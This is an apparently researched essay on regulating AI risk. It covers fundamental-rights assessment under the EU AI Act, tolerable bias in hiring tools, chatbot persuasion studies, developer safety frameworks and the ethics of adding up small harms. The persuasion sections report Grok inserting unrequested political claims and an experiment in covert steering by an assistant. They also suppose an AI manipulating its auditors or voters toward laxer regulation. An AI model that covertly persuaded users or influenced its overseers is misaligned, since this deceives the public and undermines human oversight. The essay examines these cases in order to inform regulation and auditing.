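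*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with experts and with developers and users of high-risk AI. It reports that many people in the field do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to rights.

Technical standards may not fill the gap either. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that a standard can certify that a product is safe but not that it respects fundamental rights, because violations depend too heavily on context and courts have to decide whether one has occurred. An engineer can check whether a lift cable holds a given weight, but whether a hiring test unlawfully excludes women depends partly on what the job involves.

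In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) argues on legal grounds that high risks to fundamental rights "cannot be considered as acceptable". The idea of acceptable risk, he explains, comes from industries such as chemicals, where some danger is inherent and a risk may stay high if the benefits justify it. Companies in those industries can trade safety, cost and profit against one another. But fundamental rights have a higher legal status than a company's economic interests, and the Act makes no exception to their protection.

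His position is less absolute than that phrase suggests, because he accepts that rights can conflict with other legitimate interests and that the law then allows necessary and proportionate restrictions. He objects to an open-ended comparison of costs and benefits in which a right carries no special weight. He also limits the claim to high risks, so it doesn't settle whether a 2-point gap in interview rates is acceptable.

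Article 27 of the Act requires a separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, and does not mention acceptability. This assessment covers the particular setting in which an organisation will use the system, so it might have exposed the Dutch repayment rules. But the requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the hiring tool does not have to do one.

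Even a compulsory assessment gives individuals little power to stop a system. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act provides no separate review in which one person's right can block a system that has passed its technical audit. Companies therefore have good reason to focus on documenting their remaining risks in a way that regulators will accept.

### The case for reasonableness

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) defends weighing costs and benefits openly. The Commission's draft of the Act would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. But a developer can always run one more test or collect one more dataset, so every company has to stop somewhere, and a rule that ignores cost gives it no principled way to decide where.

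Fraser and Bello y Villarino's best evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk. Manufacturers kept considering costs, and some consultants advised them to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect AI companies to do the same, and think a hidden trade-off is worse than one that regulators can inspect.

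They would use the reasonableness test from negligence law, which compares the likelihood and severity of a harm with the cost of a precaution and the usefulness lost by taking it. Society does not make everyone drive at 5 kilometres an hour, for example, although that would save lives. Costs would count for less than risks, and companies would have to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggest ALARP, with its test of gross disproportion, as a possible compromise. The test can also rule out a system if the risk is still too high for the benefit after every feasible precaution.

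The final text is a compromise between the two sides. It takes the phrase "technically feasible" from the Parliament's draft, but the duty covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce. That duty could be stricter than the four-fifths rule. If editing a model's internals reliably brings a 2-point gap below 1 point, leaving it at 2 is hard to defend, even though the tool's ratio of 0.96 passes the four-fifths rule. But a vendor that builds on another company's closed model may have no access to those internals.

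Human recruiters discriminate too, which is a further argument for reasonableness. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names. Suppose a tool would halve a gap of 2 points. Among 3 million applicants a year, forbidding the tool because it still discriminates would deprive 30,000 people of an interview, so a regulator who cares about the victims should hesitate to forbid it.

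The argument works only if somebody has measured the human gap for the jobs in question, and vendors have an interest in assuming that it is large. It justifies introducing the tool but not leaving the other 30,000 people without a remedy, because a company can be right to use the less biased method and still owe something to the people that method treats unfairly.

### When the law permits a disparity

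Discrimination law itself permits some disparities, which is the most effective reply to the claim that rights allow no balancing. In the EU, a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the United States, an employer can defend a similar rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute.

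Suppose a warehouse requires its workers to lift 25-kilogram boxes, and fewer women than men can do it. The requirement is probably lawful if the job is lifting those boxes, but probably unlawful if a cheap hoist could lift them or if the vacancy is for a bookkeeper. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and minimum test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work.

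*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of reasoning into a method for assessing AI. The method uses "definitional balancing", which settles conflicts between rights by analysing proportionality, and its conclusions can be revised if circumstances change. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* likewise interprets the Act's underlying aim as a proportionate balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and rights.

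The reply refutes the view that every disparity violates a right, but it doesn't show that a company may tolerate a certain amount of violation. When a court finds the lifting test justified, it decides that the test is not unlawful discrimination at all. That decision depends on the reason for the disparity, which a numerical band leaves out. A 20-point gap may be lawful if the job requires heavy lifting, while a 2-point gap caused only by applicants' names has no such justification.

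In their audit, An, Huang, Lin and Tai changed only the names, so the gaps they found cannot reflect real differences in ability. If an employer treated two real applicants differently because of their names, most European lawyers would call it direct discrimination, which the law allows on grounds of race or sex only in narrow cases, such as casting an actor for a particular role. A gap among an employer's real applicants is harder to interpret, because it might come from bias, a justified requirement or both.

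Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, takes a middle position. He applies proportionality to most of the Act's requirements, but expects that bias amounting to systematic discrimination would count as an unacceptable remaining risk, because it conflicts with the right not to suffer discrimination. That seems right for bias that a company has found and can explain, but it is less helpful for bias that nobody has detected yet.

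### Possible wrongs and known ones

A company that has tested its tool carefully and found no bias still runs a risk that some remains, whereas one that sells the tool after measuring a 2-point gap caused by applicants' names knows that it will treat people unfairly. Criminal justice draws a similar distinction. Every country that holds trials accepts some risk of convicting innocent people, but no judge may convict a defendant they know to be innocent. A standard can sensibly limit the risk of undetected bias, for instance by requiring tests sensitive enough to detect a 1-point gap. But calling a known bias an acceptable residual risk hides the fact that unfair treatment is almost certain.

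One objection is that if statistical near-certainty turned every risk into a wrong, nobody could build anything. Builders of a large bridge also know that accidents will probably kill somebody, and people don't accuse them of murder. But an accident is a failure of the builders' plan, and they don't treat any worker worse than another because of who that worker is. The hiring tool does harm through its normal operation, by giving each of the 3 million people a lower chance of an interview because of their group, including those who get one anyway.

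The number of people the tool wrongs depends on why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because of the loss it causes, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued, the 60,000 lost interviews are the natural place to start. If unequal treatment is itself the wrong, the tool wrongs 3 million people, 50 times as many. Deciding between these views would change the estimated severity of the harm far more than a better measurement of the gap would.

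In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth, even if they lose nothing by it. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person who does it, not on that person's intentions. A head teacher who seats Black pupils on one side of a room and white pupils on the other demeans the Black pupils, even if every seat is equally good, whereas dividing the pupils by surname would not be wrong.

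Hellman's account explains a kind of discrimination that every measure above would miss. Suppose a recruitment website asks only applicants with foreign-sounding names to prove that they are not criminals. The check takes ten seconds and everyone passes. The selection ratio is 1, the error rates are equal and nobody loses an interview, but the website still insults the people it singles out.

The account is harder to apply to the original hiring tool. If the gap comes from thousands of tiny statistical weights that no applicant or employer can see, it is not obvious that the tool expresses anything about anyone's worth. In later work, Hellman argues that some such disparities are also objectionable because they compound an earlier injustice. A tool does this if it marks women down for lacking training that employers unfairly denied them. This objection varies in strength, and an employer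 might sometimes have a stronger reason to use the tool anyway, such as the safety of hospital patients. By contrast, Hellman holds that even a small amount of demeaning treatment is harmful.

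## How much persuasion can a standard tolerate, and when does it become manipulation?

A standard for manipulation has to specify which kind of influence it covers before it can limit the amount. Halving the number of deaths or unfair rejections does some good, but halving the number of people whom AI persuades may do harm. Suppose one health chatbot persuades 10,000 smokers to quit by accurately explaining the risks, and another persuades 10,000 cancer patients to refuse chemotherapy by inventing a cure. A limit based only on the number of people persuaded would treat both chatbots the same.

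### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation. One tradition treats manipulation as a relative of deception. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulators' own ideals. On this view, a car dealer manipulates a customer if he praises an engine he knows is faulty, but is only mistaken if he believes the engine is good. This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody knows whether it has anything like a belief about the engine.

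The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. A countdown clock on a booking site can be manipulative in this sense even if the offer really ends in five minutes. This definition may be too broad, since a charity's photograph of a hungry child also affects people before they reflect.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Their account fits a gambling app that sends its offers late at night, when its data show that a user is lonely and likely to bet. It fits less well when the manipulation is open. A companion app that tries to make users feel guilty for leaving hides nothing, and a user may give in while knowing what the app is doing.

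### The tests in EU law

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, draws on all three ideas. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For manipulative techniques, the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it, so it does not depend on what a chatbot intends.

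A chatbot that poses as a bank employee and talks a pensioner into transferring her savings meets every part of the test. The test is harder to apply to political influence. If a chatbot secretly steers a million people towards one candidate, it may well impair their decisions, but no individual voter has lost money or health, and it is unclear who has suffered the significant harm.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists persuasion as a way to distort beliefs but doesn't explain when it does so. Since the Code also requires companies to define their risk tiers by capability, the obvious measure is how far a model can shift people's opinions, which researchers have measured extensively.

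### What a conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point.

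Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule against false claims would therefore make these models more honest, but probably not much less persuasive.

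Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. According to a press release about the study, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later. They add that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, despite instructions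 to stick to facts.

By 2026, AI could beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced, as it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

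Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. In one of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy approach, among the best at changing opinions, was the worst of eight at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition, so a test that measures only changes of opinion would miss much of a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

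Whether these conversations count as manipulation depends on which account of manipulation is used. In the contest with the debaters, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who changes their mind after reading them is responding to evidence, and so seems to be reasoning. But hardly anyone can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. The influence is harder to call hidden, at least in the election study, because those participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

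### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple estimate connects these results to a whole population:

population shift = effect of one conversation × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a candidate's chatbot reaches 5 per cent of voters a month before an election and moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of that effect lasts until polling day. Average opinion in the electorate then moves by 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

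| Input | Range | Shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of one conversation** | 2 to 16 points | 0.04 to 0.32 points |
| **Share of the effect that lasts** | 14 to 100 per cent | 0.07 to 0.5 points |
| **Share of people reached** | 0.5 to 50 per cent | 0.02 to 2 points |

The figures for the effect of one conversation come from the experiments. The lower figure for how long the effect lasts comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The upper figure assumes that the conversation happens on polling day.

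Reach is the largest source of uncertainty because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. If each user had 100 conversations during a campaign and the subject came up at random, 40 per cent of users would discuss it at least once. If a few political enthusiasts had most of these conversations, the share might be 2 per cent. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only 0.01 per cent of conversations.

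A campaign can also pay to bring voters to its own chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that this costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but they found traditional methods much easier to scale up.

Even a small shift can matter in a close election. Opinion ratings are not votes, but suppose the 0.2-point shift means that 0.2 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates would then change by 0.4 points. If every result from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point victory were equally likely, the chatbot would change the winner in one election in 50. This gives the likelihood of an outcome, which a risk threshold needs. But a good speech could have the same effect, and few people would want a regulator to limit the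 chance of a speech changing who wins.

### When nobody asks for the argument

Participants in all of these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead paid 3,160 Americans to use a general-purpose assistant for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

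The hidden campaign raised support for the side it argued by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure, although a broader index of opinion showed a small effect. The open conversation raised support by 21 points. The gap was partly because 40 per cent of the people in the hidden campaign never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people the assistant did reach, the effect was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument, so the formula above will overestimate the shift if it combines the effect of a long conversation with the number of people who hear a brief mention.

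These results are a serious problem for any limit on the amount of persuasion. The hidden campaign, which most people would call manipulation, moved support by 1 point, while the open conversation, whose purpose was obvious, moved it by 21. A limit of 5 points would permit the hidden campaign and forbid the open conversation.

A determined company might persuade users more effectively than the researchers did, because they used only written instructions, kept the assistant restrained to avoid suspicion, and did not train it to persuade. Even so, users rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased.

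### Influence campaigns in the field

OpenAI's reports on covert propaganda also suggest that reach is the limiting factor. A Russian operation's YouTube and TikTok channels, which featured an AI newsreader, had about 1,900 followers each, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos more widely. It also found no evidence that a campaign of Chinese origin to turn Americans against new data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

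OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is more mixed. It describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. An Iranian network used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

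But the high rating is weak evidence of AI's power to persuade. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. Wide circulation also does not show that readers changed their minds. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, so its record may leave out the most skilful ones.

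### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, set a capability threshold for persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders, from ordinary writers up to someone capable of leading a national political campaign. By early 2025 OpenAI rated its o3-mini model's persuasion as "human-level", as Raman and colleagues note. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. The revised version tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and a gradual change in public opinion does not easily meet the last condition. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

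There was a good case for dropping the old scale, since it measured persuasive power without distinguishing honest persuasion from dishonest. But restrictions on customers do not cover what a developer does with its own product. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, though no customer had asked for them. Grok's behaviour was obvious, but a subtler change to a chatbot's instructions might go unnoticed for longer.

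Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. This is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's old scale because it includes harm as well as ability. However, it doesn't specify how much change is substantial, and its focus on misuse again fits manipulation by outsiders better than manipulation by the developer.

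Anthropic relies on a standard of conduct outside its policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets the aim for Claude to answer political questions accurately and with balance. An auditor could test this by asking a model matching questions about rival candidates a thousand times and comparing the answers. But a model that passes can still manipulate people on other subjects, such as whether to cancel a subscription.

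Raman and colleagues propose two thresholds for persuasion and manipulation. A model crosses the first if it helps fraudsters steal sensitive information or clone identities more effectively than existing techniques do. It crosses the second if its misinformation causes immediate severe harm that rapid spread could make worse. Both thresholds require a wrong as well as an amount, so the chatbot that helps smokers quit would cross neither. But they are much narrower than the concerns behind them, which include damage to democracy and personal autonomy. The hidden campaign for or against basic income would also cross neither, because it involved no fraud and caused no immediate severe harm.

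Raman and colleagues also suggest limits on the percentage increase in misinformation's reach and on how many people engage with it, but they leave the percentages blank. Reach is the right quantity to watch because it strongly affects the estimate for an electorate. However, a developer cannot measure it before release, and afterwards much of the information belongs to social media companies.

### Can manipulation corrupt the judgement that sets the limits?

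Some people think manipulation needs special treatment because a tolerable level of risk depends on the approval of people such as the ministers who ruled on Canvey Island. Unlike a chemical explosion, a chatbot could persuade its users that chatbots need less regulation. Their approval would then no longer show that the risk was tolerable.

Suppose that 52 per cent of voters oppose a plan to relax the safety rules for AI and 48 per cent support it. If a popular chatbot secretly moves 3 per cent of all voters from opposing the plan to supporting it, the plan wins by 51 to 49, although AI is no safer than before. AI developers have an obvious interest in such a vote. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because AI companies are more likely to steer users on policies that affect the companies than on abortion. However, a shift of 1 point, the effect they measured, would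 still leave the plan's opponents ahead by 51 to 49.

The danger is greater when only a few people make the decision. If ten officials all use the same AI model every day to summarise safety reports, a 10-point effect on a decision made that day moves their average opinion by the full 10 points, 50 times the shift in the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could try to influence the people who audit it. Prior knowledge may offer only limited protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. But the participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger, whereas an inspector has colleagues, access to the original documents and a professional duty to check them.

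One reply is that advertisers and lobbyists influenced public judgement long before chatbots existed, yet people do not treat every election as void. The conflict of interest is also familiar, because newspapers report on proposals to regulate the press. Harms other than manipulation can also damage the process of approval. People who gradually lose control to AI also lose the power to object, and discrimination can keep a group out of rule-making jobs.

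The argument is therefore too weak to show that manipulation belongs in a separate category of risk, or that the tolerable amount is zero. It does show that a developer cannot defend its influence over users by citing their satisfaction, since the influence may have produced it. Somebody has to check by a method that does not depend on users' opinions. This is feasible because, as Velez and colleagues observe, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors can ask the chatbot the same questions every week and look for unexplained changes in its answers, starting with questions about how governments should regulate AI.

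## Can many small harms be added up and weighed against one catastrophe?

Suppose a regulator has money for one project this year. It could audit chatbots for covert persuasion, test hiring tools for bias, or check that engineers can still shut down the most capable models. To choose the project that prevents the most harm, the regulator needs a common unit for all three harms and a reason to think that losses to different people can be added together.

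### Four ways to build a common unit

Economists would measure harms in money, by what people would pay to avoid them, as in HSE's figure of £1 million per prevented death. A lost job interview can have a price too. If one interview in ten leads to a job, and the job is worth £5,000 more to the applicant than what they would otherwise find, the interview is worth £500.

But members of a poorer group can afford to pay less to avoid the same unfair treatment, so the method puts a lower price on discrimination when earlier discrimination has made its victims poor. Manipulation is hard to price because it changes the preferences economists use to measure the harm.

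Health economists measure harm in healthy life-years, counting a year of full health as 1 and a year of illness as a fraction. The hiring tool deprives a disadvantaged group of 60,000 interviews a year. If 1 in 50 of those applicants is depressed for six months, and depression reduces the value of that time by a fifth, they lose 120 healthy life-years in total, about as many as three people lose by dying at 40. This measure leaves out harms that don't affect health, such as when an applicant loses a job without becoming depressed or a chatbot deceives a voter.

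A third method scores each harm on several criteria and adds up the weighted scores. This can include unfairness and deception, which the other units leave out, but the choice of weights can change which harm ranks higher. Suppose loss of control scores 90 out of 100 for deaths, 100 for irreversibility and 20 for unfairness, while discrimination scores 5, 40 and 100. With equal weights, loss of control leads by 70 to 48. With 60 per cent of the weight on unfairness and 20 per cent on each of the others, discrimination leads by 69 to 50. Adding also works badly for manipulation, because an honest chatbot that persuades millions of smokers to quit would gain points for reach despite deceiving no one. Multiplying reach by deceptiveness would avoid this.

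Companies often use a severity matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. It is easy to fill in, but its bands are wide. If the top severity band is "more than 1,000 deaths", an explosion that kills 2,000 people falls in the same band as a catastrophe that kills 800 million. Discrimination could go in the bottom band, because each applicant loses little, or near the top, because so many people lose something. Koessler and colleagues note that a severity scale can also list events, such as the creation of a deepfake. That helps with manipulation that produces countable events, but not with a chatbot that slants its answers slightly for months.

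*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) objects to putting fundamental rights on any such scale. A number can make a political choice look like a scientific finding, and a percentage suggests that a company may violate a right up to a certain point. People also tend to ignore whatever nobody has quantified. The appropriate weight for each kind of error also varies with the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a sick patient than about a false alarm, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person than about acquitting a guilty one.

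These are good reasons to publish the weights, and for judges not to use them when deciding whether a company has violated someone's rights. But the regulator still has to compare the harms. If it spends £9 million on loss of control and £1 million on bias, it has judged their relative importance, and nobody can check that judgement unless it states its weights.

### A catastrophe against 60,000 job interviews

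Suppose the regulator can either fix the hiring tool or remove a flaw in a frontier model that could lead to loss of control and kill 800 million people. Professional risk analysts usually multiply a harm by its probability, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, that gives:

800,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 80,000 expected deaths a year

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 0.8. Dividing the expected deaths by 60,000 gives the weight at which the lost interviews are as bad as the risk of catastrophe.

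| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Weight of one lost interview that makes the two equal | The same weight at £1 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | 80,000 | 1.33 deaths | £1.33 million |
| **1 in 1 million** | 800 | 1/75 of a death | £13,000 |
| **1 in 100 million** | 8 | 1/7,500 of a death | £130 |
| **1 in 1 billion** | 0.8 | 1/75,000 of a death | £13 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the lost interviews outweigh it only if losing one is worse than dying. If unequal treatment is itself a wrong, the tool wrongs all 3 million applicants from the group, but each wrong would still have to be at least 1/37 as bad as a death. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the lost interviews outweigh it as long as each is worth over £13.

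The £500 estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, so the true figure might be anywhere from £50 to £5,000. Across that whole range, the catastrophe ranks first if its probability is 1 in 10,000, and the hiring tool ranks first if it is 1 in a billion. The choice of estimate changes the order only if the probability is between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300 million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 100, while the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which probability is closer to the truth. Better evidence about the flaw would therefore help the regulator more than a more accurate price for an interview.

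This holds for one tool, but a thousand such tools would mean 60 million lost interviews. Those would outweigh a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if each interview were valued above about £1,300, which is well inside the disputed range.

### Does anybody suffer the total?

All of this assumes that aggregation, adding up harms to different people, is legitimate. A famous example against it comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. His rescuers can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and waiting would not make his injury worse.

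If 100 million people were watching, they would lose nearly 2,900 years of football between them. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones however large the audience, because each viewer would lose only a quarter of an hour, and none of them could reasonably tell Jones that this matters more than his agony. In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People object as individuals, so the strongest single objection normally wins.

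Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people share Scanlon's reaction. But the argument does not depend on the football example, and many people do react this way when choosing between one death and many mild headaches.

The main problem for a ban on adding up harms is that numbers sometimes clearly matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown, so comparing their objections one at a time suggests tossing a coin. Contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that the other four still deserve to count for something.

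That reply works only if the harms are equal. Suppose one person faces 100 years of agony, and a million others each face one day less. The first person has the strongest single objection, but it is very hard to believe that the rescuers should leave the million to suffer.

### The case for adding

Derek Parfit argued that refusing to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes his example of a community of just over a million people. Someone can give one member an extra year of life, about half a million minutes, or give every other member one extra minute. Someone who refuses to add up the minutes will choose the year. If the same choice comes up once for each member, everyone gains half a million minutes but forgoes a million, so each dies about a year earlier than if the minutes had been chosen every time.

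A commenter on the same page objects that a series of acts can be bad even if no single act is. Giving someone one dose of a painkiller is fine, but giving fifty doses in fifty minutes is wrong. The reply is that doses interact, whereas a year of life for one member is worth the same whatever anybody does for the others. This seems right about the value of the outcomes, but a contractualist could still say that people have more reason to reject a principle for a million choices than a principle for one.

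Parfit's argument works because everyone takes a turn at receiving the large benefit. Discrimination mostly burdens the same people each time, so repetition makes them worse off without making everyone worse off. But the example shows why small harms to *one* person should be added together. Even opponents of aggregation can accept this, since one person suffers the total. If someone applies for 200 jobs a year through tools that lower her chance of an interview by 2 percentage points, she loses four interviews on average. Her complaint is much stronger than it would appear from any single employer's records.

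In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that harms can be added up without limit. He reasons that enough severe mutilations are worse than one death, enough slightly lesser injuries are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one, and drawing the line at any step looks arbitrary.

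Norcross adds that people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Some of those who die are children, pedestrians or people harmed by the extra pollution, so the deaths can't all be justified by saying that drivers accept the risk or benefit from the roads.

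Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion with numbers. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of death, since on average five of them would die. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, rejects the analogy in the earlier article and claims that its main argument relies on a false assumption.

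The main problem with adding up small harms without limit is that small benefits can be added up the same way. Suppose an AI assistant saves a billion people one hour each a year. That comes to about 114,000 years, or 1,400 lifetimes of 80 years. If an hour saved is worth as much as an hour of life, the company that makes the assistant could defend it even if it killed 1,000 people a year.

### Counting only harms of similar size

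Many people think that saving enough people from paralysis can matter more than saving one person from death, but that preventing headaches cannot, no matter how many. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgements. Each person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the side with the larger total. Frances Kamm has a similar principle, under which some gains are too small to consider when somebody else has much more at stake.

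In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) shows that limited aggregation faces problems when each group contains a mixture of claims, as happens with nearly every real policy. He supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments are too small to count against death.

If group A is one dying person and group B is ten people facing severe impairment, B wins. If ten people facing mild impairment then join each group, only those in A count, because they compete with severe impairments while those in B compete with a death. Adding the same harms to both groups can therefore make A win.

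One could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim in *either* group. But suppose A is 200 people facing mild impairment and B is 15 people facing severe impairment. A wins, because 150 mild impairments are enough to outweigh 15 severe ones. If a dying person joins A, the 200 mild claims no longer count, because they are too weak compared with a death. The 15 severe impairments outweigh one death, so adding someone who needs help more urgently makes A lose.

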